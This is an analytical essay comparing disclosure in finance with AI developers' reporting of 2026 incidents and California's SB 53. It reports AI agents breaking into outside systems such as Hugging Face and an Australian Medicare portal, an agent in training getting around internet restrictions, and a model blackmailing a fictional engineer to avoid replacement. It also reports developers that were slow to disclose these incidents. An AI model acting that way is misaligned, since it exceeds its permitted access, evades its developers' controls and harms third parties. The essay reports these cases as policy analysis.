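These cases are the fairest test of whether reputation alone makes companies publish, because they predate California's law. A company that publishes on time under that law may be doing so to avoid a fine rather than bad publicity.

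### Did anyone pay for it?

The lapses did draw criticism. Sixty British politicians signed a letter in August 2025 accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a report. Google and xAI each eventually published a model card, perhaps sooner because of criticism, but by then millions of people had access to the models.

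Customers who left over missing disclosures are harder to find. On July 14, 2025, five days after xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI got contracts of the same size. The department had presumably made its choice earlier and could ask for information that the public didn't have, but the missing card didn't stop the deal.

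Visible product failures have had more consequences for developers than silence has. Grok posted antisemitic messages the day before Grok 4 came out, and Wired reported that the federal government's purchasing agency then dropped xAI from a planned agreement. Even this penalty was short, because the agency signed an agreement with xAI in September.

Share prices provide only anecdotal evidence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8, 2023, after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. Investors were worried about the product's quality, and Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so the fall is little evidence of how investors react to safety problems. An event study of OpenAI or Anthropic wasn't possible during the incidents of summer 2026 because neither company was publicly traded.

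Reported revenue at both companies kept rising through the 2026 incidents. This is some evidence against the view that customers punish unsafe developers, but it isn't conclusive, because revenue might have grown faster without the incidents. Suppose a developer's annual revenue grows from $10 billion to $30 billion in a year when its agents break into another company's systems, and would otherwise have grown to $33 billion. An outsider would see that revenue had tripled, but not that the incident had cost the developer $3 billion, or 9% of the sales it would otherwise have made.

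The revenue figures are also uncertain. They often come from unnamed sources and are given as a "run rate", which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. They are unaudited, and companies can differ in whether they count the share of sales that goes to cloud providers. Many business customers have annual contracts, so those who want to leave may stay for months. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins, so a customer who switched from one to the other would not have avoided the problem.

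### What would show that reputation protects outsiders

A convincing study would look at incidents that harmed only people who had no dealings with the developer. It would have to find a loss larger than the expected cost of fines, lawsuits and new regulation, because a fall in the share price that only reflects an expected lawsuit is evidence that the law works. It would also have to separate customers' concern for strangers from their fear that the same fault will affect them. A case of biological misuse would separate these better than a break-in would.

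If more developers list their shares, event studies will become possible, but they will need many incidents. Suppose a developer's share price typically moves 3% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, or about 5.2% (3 × √3) over three days. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 1% at the usual significance level, a researcher would need roughly 210 incidents ((2.8 × 5.2)²). With fourteen incidents, as in the British study, the average loss would have to be almost 4% for the same chance of detection.

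Researchers could get an answer sooner from customer records. Developers and cloud providers know which customers renewed after an incident, and could let researchers compare the renewal rate with that of a developer that had no incident. Researchers could also ask corporate buyers to choose between hypothetical models that differ in price and in what the developer has published. If buyers would pay more for a model with a published report on reliability, but not for one with a report on biological risk, the pattern from finance would also apply to AI.

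The best way to test whether silence is punished would be to compare similar models released with and without a system card where the law doesn't require one. If the voluntary position is right, the developer without a card will lose sales or have to cut its price, even when the missing information concerns a danger only to third parties.

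## Whether bad news is reported truthfully and in time

A developer usually publishes a system card along with a product it wants to sell, so a lot of the news in it is good. It is harder for a company to volunteer news that could scare its customers away. Banks have faced this problem for more than a century, while AI developers have faced it for only a few years. Reputation matters at least as much to banks, since a bank that loses its depositors' trust can fail within days.

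### Clearing houses in a panic

In 1853, the banks of New York founded a clearing house to settle checks drawn on one another. It required its members to publish weekly statements of their loans, deposits and cash. It could inspect a member's books and expel a bank that broke the rules. Depositors had no federal insurance, so they had good reason to read the figures.

The economist Gary Gorton wrote in 1985 that during a panic, clearing houses stopped publishing the accounts of individual banks and released only the total for all members. New York's clearing house did this in 1873 and 1907. A bank that ran short of cash could borrow certificates from a clearing house committee against its loans and securities, and the other members accepted these certificates in place of cash. If the borrower failed, all the members shared the loss. The clearing house kept the borrowers' names secret.

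Suppose five banks of equal size hold cash worth 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35% of their deposits, and the legal minimum is 25%. Anyone could see which two were short in a normal week, but in a panic depositors would see only the combined figure, exactly 25%, and couldn't tell whether any bank was short.

The theory of unravelling predicts that the strongest bank would publish its own figures to attract depositors. But that bank had agreed to share the losses on the weaker banks' certificates, so it would have lost money if there were a run on them, and it also risked expulsion for publishing. An industry body can therefore stop the unravelling that would otherwise reveal bad news. The secrecy may have saved banks that were sound but short of cash, but it also deprived depositors of information in the weeks when they most needed it.

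The clearing house had a strong reason to find out the truth itself, because its members would lose money if it lent to a bank that failed. AI developers don't pay for each other's accidents, so a joint body of developers would have less reason to look closely.

Membership was also optional. In 1903, the New York Clearing House told trust companies, which took deposits much as banks did but under looser rules, to hold more cash if they used its services. Most gave up the services instead, and trust companies suffered the worst runs of 1907.

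### What investment banks told the SEC

In the early 1990s, the big US securities firms traded many of their derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) through affiliates that no agency supervised. After some of their customers lost heavily in 1994, six firms formed the Derivatives Policy Group and agreed in March 1995 to report voluntarily to the SEC and the futures regulator. The reports covered the affiliates' largest credit exposures and an estimate of how much each affiliate could lose in two weeks of bad markets. Regulators couldn't inspect the affiliates or make them hold more capital.

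Three years later, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed after borrowing heavily from Wall Street, and all six firms contributed to its rescue. A group of senior US regulators then recommended that Congress authorize the agencies to require reports on the affiliates' risks. Congress instead passed a law in 1999 that let investment banks volunteer for supervision.

The SEC started a larger voluntary program in 2004. The European Union was about to require foreign financial groups to have a supervisor for the whole group, which the largest US investment banks lacked. Five of them joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. They gave the SEC regular reports on the whole group's accounts, capital, market risks, credit exposures and ready cash, and let SEC staff inspect the parent company. In return, their brokerage businesses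 could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed.

Bear Stearns met the program's capital and cash requirements until the week it collapsed in March 2008. Its capital ratio looked healthy because the formula treated highly rated mortgage securities as low-risk. The cash requirement assumed that a bank could still borrow against good collateral in a crisis, but lenders refused to accept even good collateral from Bear Stearns. The firm's ready cash fell from about $18 billion on Monday to $2 billion on Thursday night.

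The SEC's inspector general concluded in September 2008 that the staff had seen several warning signs before the collapse. Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' equity, so a 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its shareholders. It was also concentrating on mortgages, and its models for valuing them had known weaknesses. Yet the staff didn't make the firm borrow less or hold fewer mortgages. (The division that ran the program disputed much of this criticism.)

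Bear Stearns's supervisors relied on measures that didn't show the danger, and they didn't act on the signs they did see. The inspector general didn't find that the firm had lied in its reports. Similarly, an AI developer could accurately report its scores on every agreed test while the danger came from something the tests didn't cover.

SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the program on September 26, 2008. By then Lehman was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill had agreed to sell themselves to banks, and the other two firms had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Cox, who had long favored light regulation, said that "voluntary regulation does not work" and that the firms' freedom to leave had weakened the program from the start. That explanation may understate the SEC's responsibility, since its staff could have pressed Bear Stearns harder and found out whether it would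 really leave.

### LIBOR

LIBOR was an interest rate that lenders used to set payments on mortgages, corporate loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each morning, 16 large banks told a British trade association what they thought they would have to pay to borrow dollars from other banks. The association dropped the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight to get the rate. It also published each bank's answer the same day.

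This publicity gave a troubled bank a reason to lie. When banks grew afraid to lend to each other in 2007, a bank that gave a high answer was admitting that other banks didn't trust it. Barclays gave some of the highest answers that summer, and a journalist publicly asked what was wrong with the bank. Its managers then told the staff who prepared the answers to lower them so that Barclays wouldn't stand out. US and British authorities fined Barclays about $450 million in 2012 for this and for a separate scheme in which traders had influenced the rate to make money. Other banks later paid billions of dollars over their own LIBOR misconduct.

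The lie improved the bank's apparent health more than it changed the average, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the 16 banks' true borrowing costs run from 3.01% to 3.16% in steps of 0.01 percentage points. The middle eight average 3.085%. If the eight banks with costs above 3.08% all claim to pay 3.08%, the average falls by only 0.0125 percentage points, to 3.0725%. But the weakest bank looks healthier by 0.08 points, and its reported cost is the same as that of eight others.

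Outsiders found it hard to prove that banks were understating their borrowing costs, partly because banks had almost stopped making the loans in question. Each bank was estimating the price of a loan it might not have been able to get. In April 2008, a Barclays employee admitted to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the bank's LIBOR estimates weren't honest. Five days later, the Wall Street Journal reported bankers' doubts about LIBOR. The trade association said it would review the rate, and the three-month dollar rate rose by about 0.17 percentage points in two days, which suggests that some banks had been understating their costs and feared discovery. Even so, in October the International Monetary Fund concluded that dollar LIBOR was still an accurate measure of what a typical sound bank paid to borrow.

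Unravelling happens only if buyers can check what a company publishes, and nobody could check a LIBOR answer against an actual loan. Some of what AI developers publish is just as hard to check, such as a developer's opinion that the risk from its internal models is "low". An outsider can, however, verify that an agent entered somebody's network.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers had to decide what to do after AI agents in training or testing entered other organizations' systems, or tried to. The table covers the best-known cases, with all dates in 2026 and those for the Medicare case in Australian time.

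| Incident | Event | Developer discovered it | Victim notified | Made public | By whom | Critical safety incident under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | By July 30 | Unclear | July 30 | Anthropic | Probably not |
| Google: three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Press, then confirmed by Google | Probably not |
| OpenAI: dormant wiki and other sites | From May 24 | Probably by June 21 | Unclear | September 4 | Outside researchers | Probably not |
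| OpenAI: University of New Mexico (attempt failed) | May 25–26 | Unclear | Disputed | September 23 | Outside researchers and press | No |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | June 19 (June 18 in the US) | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | Australian government and outside researchers | Probably not |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 19–20 | July 20; it already knew of the attack | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No, according to the state |
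| OpenAI: outside chatbot | September 20 | Within minutes | Unclear | By September 25 | OpenAI | Probably not |

The table omits incidents that nobody has disclosed or discovered, so it can't show what share of incidents developers disclose. It probably also overrepresents OpenAI, which outsiders have investigated more closely than its competitors. But most of the incidents in the table took more than two months to become public, and outsiders often revealed them.

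Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already canceled them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same attack. This was about ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

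OpenAI announced its role the next day. The delay was mostly because the company hadn't noticed what its agents were doing. It later admitted that it hadn't monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In Dye's model, investors forgive a silent company because it may have nothing to disclose. A developer that monitors its agents poorly will often have nothing to disclose, and outsiders can't easily tell it apart from one that is hiding something.

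### The Medicare portal and the University of New Mexico

OpenAI's delay in reporting a breach in Australia was only partly due to not knowing about it. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that wasn't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives unusually exact dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the security team had recorded it.

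OpenAI's notice was easy to miss. The company emailed it to an address where the public can report security flaws, and described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had found. Staff at the agency first read the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

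The tabled documents also show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. A victim may also want a breach kept quiet, at least until it has repaired the damage, so a developer can't always publish as soon as it has told the victim.

In New Mexico, agents tried repeatedly to retrieve an archival photograph from the state university's digital library. They failed, and the university found no sign that its systems or data had been compromised. Source NM's *New Mexico AG Torrez urges Congress for AI regulation* (2026) credits the discovery to Transluce, an AI research lab that published its findings on September 23. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had contacted the university. But KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push* reports that state officials later said the university and the state's justice department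 had learned of the incident from the Times, four months after it happened. Attorney General Raúl Torrez asked the university to confirm whether OpenAI had contacted it directly. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI emailed the wrong inbox, as in Australia, or if it contacted the university only after the press had started asking questions.

Torrez and a state legislator want developers to report a loss of control within 24 hours. They also propose that the owners of data centers in the state alert it to "anomalous" use by their AI customers. The second duty is more original because the warning would come from someone other than the developer.

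### One disclosure leads to others

Nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organizations. The earliest incident happened in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta also disclosed an intrusion by one of its systems. Google became at least the fourth major developer to admit such an intrusion, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. Its Gemini model gained access to three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, after a press report.

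This sequence resembles unravelling. Once one leading developer had admitted a break-in, the public had reason to suspect that others were hiding similar ones, so a company gained more by speaking first. Alternatively, the other developers may not have thought to search their records until they heard about Hugging Face. In either case, OpenAI's disclosure helped bring out information about its competitors, a kind of benefit that Admati and Pfleiderer argued firms ignore when they decide what to publish.

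Google's case fits this account less well, because its confirmation came about two months after OpenAI's. If customers assumed the worst about silent developers over the summer, that pressure wasn't enough to make Google disclose anything before the press reported it.

### When the clock starts

None of these incidents clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The state said that even the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If that attack didn't meet the definition even under the clause on deceptive models, the milder incidents probably didn't either.

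Even if they had qualified, the law would have allowed long delays. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a developer must report within 15 days "of discovering the critical safety incident", so the 15 days don't start until the developer notices the incident. The Medicare breach happened on June 19, and OpenAI had recorded it by August 12. If OpenAI discovered it on August 12, a report would have been due by August 27, 69 days after the breach. California's Office of Emergency Services would have had no duty to pass the report on to the Australian government.

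Counting the deadline from discovery is reasonable, since developers can't report an event they don't know about, but it also gives them a reason to look less carefully, much as a duty to publish test results can discourage testing. The statute also doesn't define discovery, which could mean the moment a monitoring program flags the activity, an employee reads the alert, or the company's lawyers decide that the event qualifies. A stricter law could set a minimum standard for monitoring, so that a developer couldn't delay its deadline by not checking its logs.

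SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. This could help in cases like the one in New Mexico, where outsiders found the traces, but public reports must meet the same high threshold. Ziosi and her colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Research or security?

OpenAI's explanation for one of its longest silences shows that prompt disclosure can depend heavily on which department handles an incident. In May, its agents began exchanging answers and coordinating their work on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a report by outside researchers, who counted about 17,000 posts there. A volunteer moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them. Someone browsed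 the site from OpenAI's network on June 21, and the agents stopped editing the next day, so somebody at the company very likely knew about the activity by then.

The public learned of the episode only 75 days later, when the researchers published their report on September 4. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode. It said it had historically treated misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) as a research question to discuss in system cards and papers. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face attack under its procedure for security incidents, which led to an announcement within a day of the company making the connection.

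This explanation is plausible, because agents writing on an abandoned wiki look more like a curiosity than an attack. But it means a developer's internal classification of an event can determine whether the public hears about it in a day or in several months. OpenAI pointed out that the industry had no standard for reporting such behavior, and promised to publish its own framework within weeks.

### Eighty incidents or twenty-seven

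On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging public nuisance and violations of the state's unfair competition law. The lawsuit contains the clearest evidence so far of a gap between what a developer tells the public and what it tells investigators. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. By those figures, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the cases to the public.

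Both numbers come from the state's complaint, which no court has tested. Most of the 80 cases may have been minor, and IBTimes UK points out that the number doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The two totals may also be based on different definitions of losing control. OpenAI was still reviewing its records, so it may have intended to publish more. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson called its effort "extensive and transparent" and complained that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major lab had identified.

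The state also claims that OpenAI hadn't provided details of dozens of other incidents, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). NPR adds that the state accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. If these claims are true, OpenAI hadn't disclosed everything even after the attorney general subpoenaed it around the start of October. The company said then that it looked forward to providing information, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports.

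In the lawsuit, the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its products. It seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, and an order to change how the company tests its models might cost far more.

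### Bad news that developers published themselves

Developers have also disclosed a good deal of unflattering information without a clear legal duty to do so. OpenAI looked reticent in late July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's short update with the detailed account that its victim, Hugging Face, had published. But in an update to its original announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike and the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research.

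On August 26, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), posted the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had also compromised parts of its internal research systems, which no outsider could have seen.

OpenAI limited the outside review, though, by asking METR and Redwood to look only at events between July 7 and 13 (Fortune, 2026). That window was sensible for explaining the attack on Hugging Face, but it left out the wiki and the Medicare portal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach two weeks before the reports came out, while the Australian government still did not know about it.

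OpenAI became quicker to disclose incidents in September. On September 25, it revealed that its agents had used SEC and Census Bureau websites in unexpected ways. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) notes that the agents had read only public information there, and that most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed was routine research. The same day, Transluce reported a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website, apparently by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI also told dozens of organizations that its agents might have misused their sites, according to Ekonomist's *OpenAI kabul etti*, which relays a BBC report. It also admitted to at least 53 cases in which an agent had moved ChatGPT users' images to outside platforms, which would have been very hard for anyone else to discover.

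The best case for voluntary disclosure may be the September 20 incident, when an OpenAI agent in training got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI disclosed the incident within five days and paused other work with its most capable models. However, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the behavior within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before staff intervened.

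By then OpenAI was under investigation in California, and dozens of journalists and researchers were looking for further incidents. OpenAI may have disclosed the September incident quickly because it expected somebody else to find it. Reputational pressure would still have worked in that case, but it would have depended on outsiders with the time and skill to search. Outsiders can find posts on a public wiki, but not an agent's activity inside a company's own network.

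Developers also published bad news before this scrutiny began. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, described tests in which the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. In November 2025, roughly two months after detecting the activity, the company disclosed that hackers had used its Claude Code tool in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations. It also invited METR to review a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI similarly reported misaligned actions by a model in internal use and described the changes it made to its training and monitoring.

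These disclosures gave other developers useful warnings, but most were less damaging to Anthropic than the break-ins of 2026. The blackmail happened in a fictional scenario and had no real victim. Anthropic attributed the espionage to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and reporting how it caught the hackers also made the company look vigilant. Its announcement of its three break-ins is stronger evidence of candor because the company was largely at fault, although a competitor had already made a similar admission.

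### Anthropic rewrites its own terms

A company that discloses voluntarily can also change what it has promised to do about bad news. Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company's objection to acting alone, which Thomas quotes, is a serious argument, because a pause by one developer might only let a less careful one take the lead. But a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would set the company back, and it would do so for as long as competitors keep going.

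Under the new version, Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of its safety goals. Unlike a system card, a regular report can describe the models a company is using internally at the time. Readers may therefore understand Anthropic's risks better than before, though the company now makes a weaker promise about what it will do if those risks grow.

Anthropic published the new policy and explained the change, as SB 53 requires. But California can't fine a developer for breaking a promise that it has already removed from its framework. An AI developer can't leave SB 53 as easily as the investment banks could leave the SEC's program, but it can lower its own standard. Anthropic could also shorten its risk reports or publish them less often, as long as it announced the change and still published the summaries that the law requires.

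## Whether mandates produce better information

A law can stop a company from breaking a promise to publish, but the company may comply and still tell readers very little. Economists have argued since the 1960s over whether US securities law gave investors anything useful. Their studies are the best evidence on what a disclosure mandate can achieve, and California's SB 53 now adds almost a year of experience with AI developers.

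### The laws of 1933 and 1934

The Securities Act of 1933 required companies to publish detailed information before selling new shares to the public. In 1964 the economist George Stigler tested whether this had helped buyers. He compared large share issues from the 1920s with issues from 1949 to 1955, tracking each issue's price relative to the market for five years. For example, if a new share rises from $20 to $22 while the market rises by 25%, the buyer's investment is worth 88% of what it would have been worth in the market (1.10 ÷ 1.25).

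Buyers of new shares did badly both before and after the law. After one year, the average new share was about 18% behind the market in both periods. After four years, shares issued in the 1920s were 47% behind and those issued after the law were 28% behind, a statistically significant difference. By the fifth year the difference had narrowed and was no longer significant. Stigler concluded that the law had done little for investors.

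Irwin Friend and Edward Herman argued in a reply that same year that Stigler had made errors in his data and dismissed results that favored the law. They also disagreed with him about why the returns on new shares varied much less after 1933. Stigler suspected that the SEC had kept risky young companies out of the market, which could be a drawback. Friend and Herman thought that buyers were better informed and encountered fewer frauds.

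Carol Simon's 1989 study helps explain the disagreement. She compared new issues from before and after the law, both on the New York Stock Exchange and elsewhere. The law made little difference to average returns on the exchange, which already had its own disclosure rules. But before the law, investors had overpaid for the shares of new companies that traded elsewhere, and afterwards they no longer did. The mandate seems to have helped most where nobody else required disclosure.

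George Benston (1973) studied the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires listed companies to publish regular accounts. Companies on the New York exchange already published their profits, but only about 62% of the roughly 500 in his sample published their sales. If investors valued the sales figures, the shares of the other 38% should have behaved differently once the law forced those companies to publish. Benston found no measurable difference in returns or riskiness.

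Critics objected that sales were a poor test of the law, because investors already had the profit figures. The comparison would also miss any benefit common to both groups. For example, if the threat of prosecution made every company's accounts more honest, both groups' shares would gain and Benston would find no difference.

### Smaller companies and the cost of complying

Later changes in the law provide better tests, because they applied to companies that had been disclosing much less. Until 1964, companies whose shares traded over the counter (through dealers, not on an exchange) could avoid most of the duties of the 1934 Act. Congress then extended those duties to the larger over-the-counter companies. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) compared the companies that had to change most with similar, unaffected companies on the New York exchange.

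Between the law's first proposal and the date it took effect, shares in the most affected companies gained between 11.5% and 22.1% more than the comparison group. They gained roughly another 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply. For a company worth $10 million, even the low end of the 11.5% to 22.1% range is $1.15 million, probably far more than the accounts cost to prepare.

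This result counts against Easterbrook and Fischel's prediction that owners would volunteer any disclosure that adds more to the share price than it costs. Managers may have preferred secrecy because it let them run the company for their own benefit, or investors may not have trusted a promise to keep disclosing unless the law enforced it. Greenstone and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the shareholders' gain came at the expense of insiders, so the benefit to society may have been smaller than that gain.

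Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz (2005) found a less favorable result among very small companies. The OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic system that displayed prices for thousands of these companies, began in 1999 to remove those that didn't file accounts with the SEC or another regulator. About three-quarters of the companies that hadn't been filing, more than 2,600 in all, left the Bulletin Board. Most moved to the Pink Sheets, a market with no such requirement.

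Shares in companies that began to file became easier to trade. Shares in companies that had already been filing also became easier to trade and rose in price, although the rule did not change what those companies published. Bushee and Leuz attributed this to one company's disclosures benefiting other companies, as Admati and Pfleiderer had predicted. Investors in the companies that left generally lost money and had no more information than before.

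The two results are consistent if compliance has a large fixed cost. Suppose filing costs $200,000 a year and raises a company's value by 5%. A company worth $100 million gains $5 million and stays, while one worth $2 million gains only $100,000, less than the cost of filing, and leaves.

Frontier AI developers can easily afford to write a system card, so few would leave a market to avoid that expense. But they can avoid public disclosure by not releasing a model. SB 53's transparency reports are due at deployment, so a developer with a model that is alarming but useful for its own research could keep it inside the company and report on it only in confidence. The missing information would then concern some of the most capable models, which is the opposite of the Bulletin Board's problem.

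### Warnings that fit any company

A company that remains subject to a mandate may still fill its reports with standard wording. Since 2005, the SEC has required most listed companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the typical annual report roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013. New requirements on three subjects, including risk factors, accounted for nearly all the growth. The reports also became more repetitive and harder to read.

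The warnings do carry some information. John Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that investors reacted to what they wrote. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) counted the names, places, dates and amounts in risk factors, and found that the market reacted more strongly to specific ones. For example, "Attackers copied data on 40,000 customers in March" is more specific than "We may suffer a cyberattack," which is true of every company.

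Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard (2016) compared companies' risk disclosures before and after the 2005 rule. Before the rule, companies could choose to list their risks in return for some protection against shareholder lawsuits. Those at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, updated the wording more often and wrote more clearly. After the rule, the gap closed, mostly because companies at lower risk of being sued improved their disclosures. If the leading AI developers already publish a lot, the most a disclosure law can probably achieve is a similar improvement among those that publish least.

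### SB 53's first year

SB 53's author said in February, a month after the law took effect, that it was too soon to judge it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The law is still hard to judge because the largest developers all became subject to it on the same day, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index could at least serve as a baseline, since its researchers finished it just before the law took effect.

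Disclosure did improve in some ways. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a system card, but it published one for each of its models that drew a complaint under SB 53 in 2026. Developers also wrote documents specifically for the regulators. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and her colleagues describe a similar purpose for SB 53. They say the law is meant to produce evidence for later decisions, because lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad policies and those who wait may leave the public exposed. (One of that report's writers now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the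 developers' reports.) By that standard, a disclosure is useful if the state can check it and learn something new from it.

### Can outsiders check a framework?

In February the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as high-risk for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

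OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it could also work independently over long periods, and that it didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex could. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI may always have intended this, but a reader of the framework couldn't have known that before the release, and a framework has little value as a disclosure if the company can decide what it means afterwards.

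A later complaint is easier to check. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relays Fortune's reporting, OpenAI committed in its May 2026 framework to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each danger gets a level from one to three, which determines the safeguards. The Midas Project looked for these levels in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and said it found none.

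OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it says remains the basis of its approach. It describes the May document as explaining how its practices meet regulatory requirements. OpenAI did not hide Astra's cybersecurity risk, which it rated "critical". But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the most important risk that summer, when OpenAI's agents were breaking into other companies' systems.

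The Midas Project made this complaint without a subpoena or an inside source, which counts in favor of a duty to publish. But it could do so only because OpenAI had made a specific promise. If OpenAI had written that it would "consider loss of control where appropriate", there would have been no ratings to look for. Since SB 53 lets developers set their own standards, cautious lawyers will recommend vague frameworks, much as they recommend vague risk factors. Ziosi and her colleagues think early choices, including how detailed the frameworks should be, will shape the law for years.

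The remedy may be for the state to decide what developers must promise. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened recommended on November 18 that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) lists these recommendations along with wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Such standards would make developers' reports easier to compare, but the state would have to know which tests are worth running, and Polinsky and Shavell doubted that it would.

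California also needs auditors to check compliance with its AI laws. From January 2029, they must register before selling these audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. They may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. Newsom has ordered agencies to move some of the deadlines in these laws forward by about a year. Until the system is running, journalists and nonprofits are doing much of the checking in public.

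### What the state has learned

Nobody outside the government knows how many reports developers have filed under SB 53. The first public summary is due on January 1, 2027, and it may be short because the state doesn't count even the Hugging Face attack as a critical safety incident. Early on, the Office of Emergency Services hadn't released its official reporting system and offered contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

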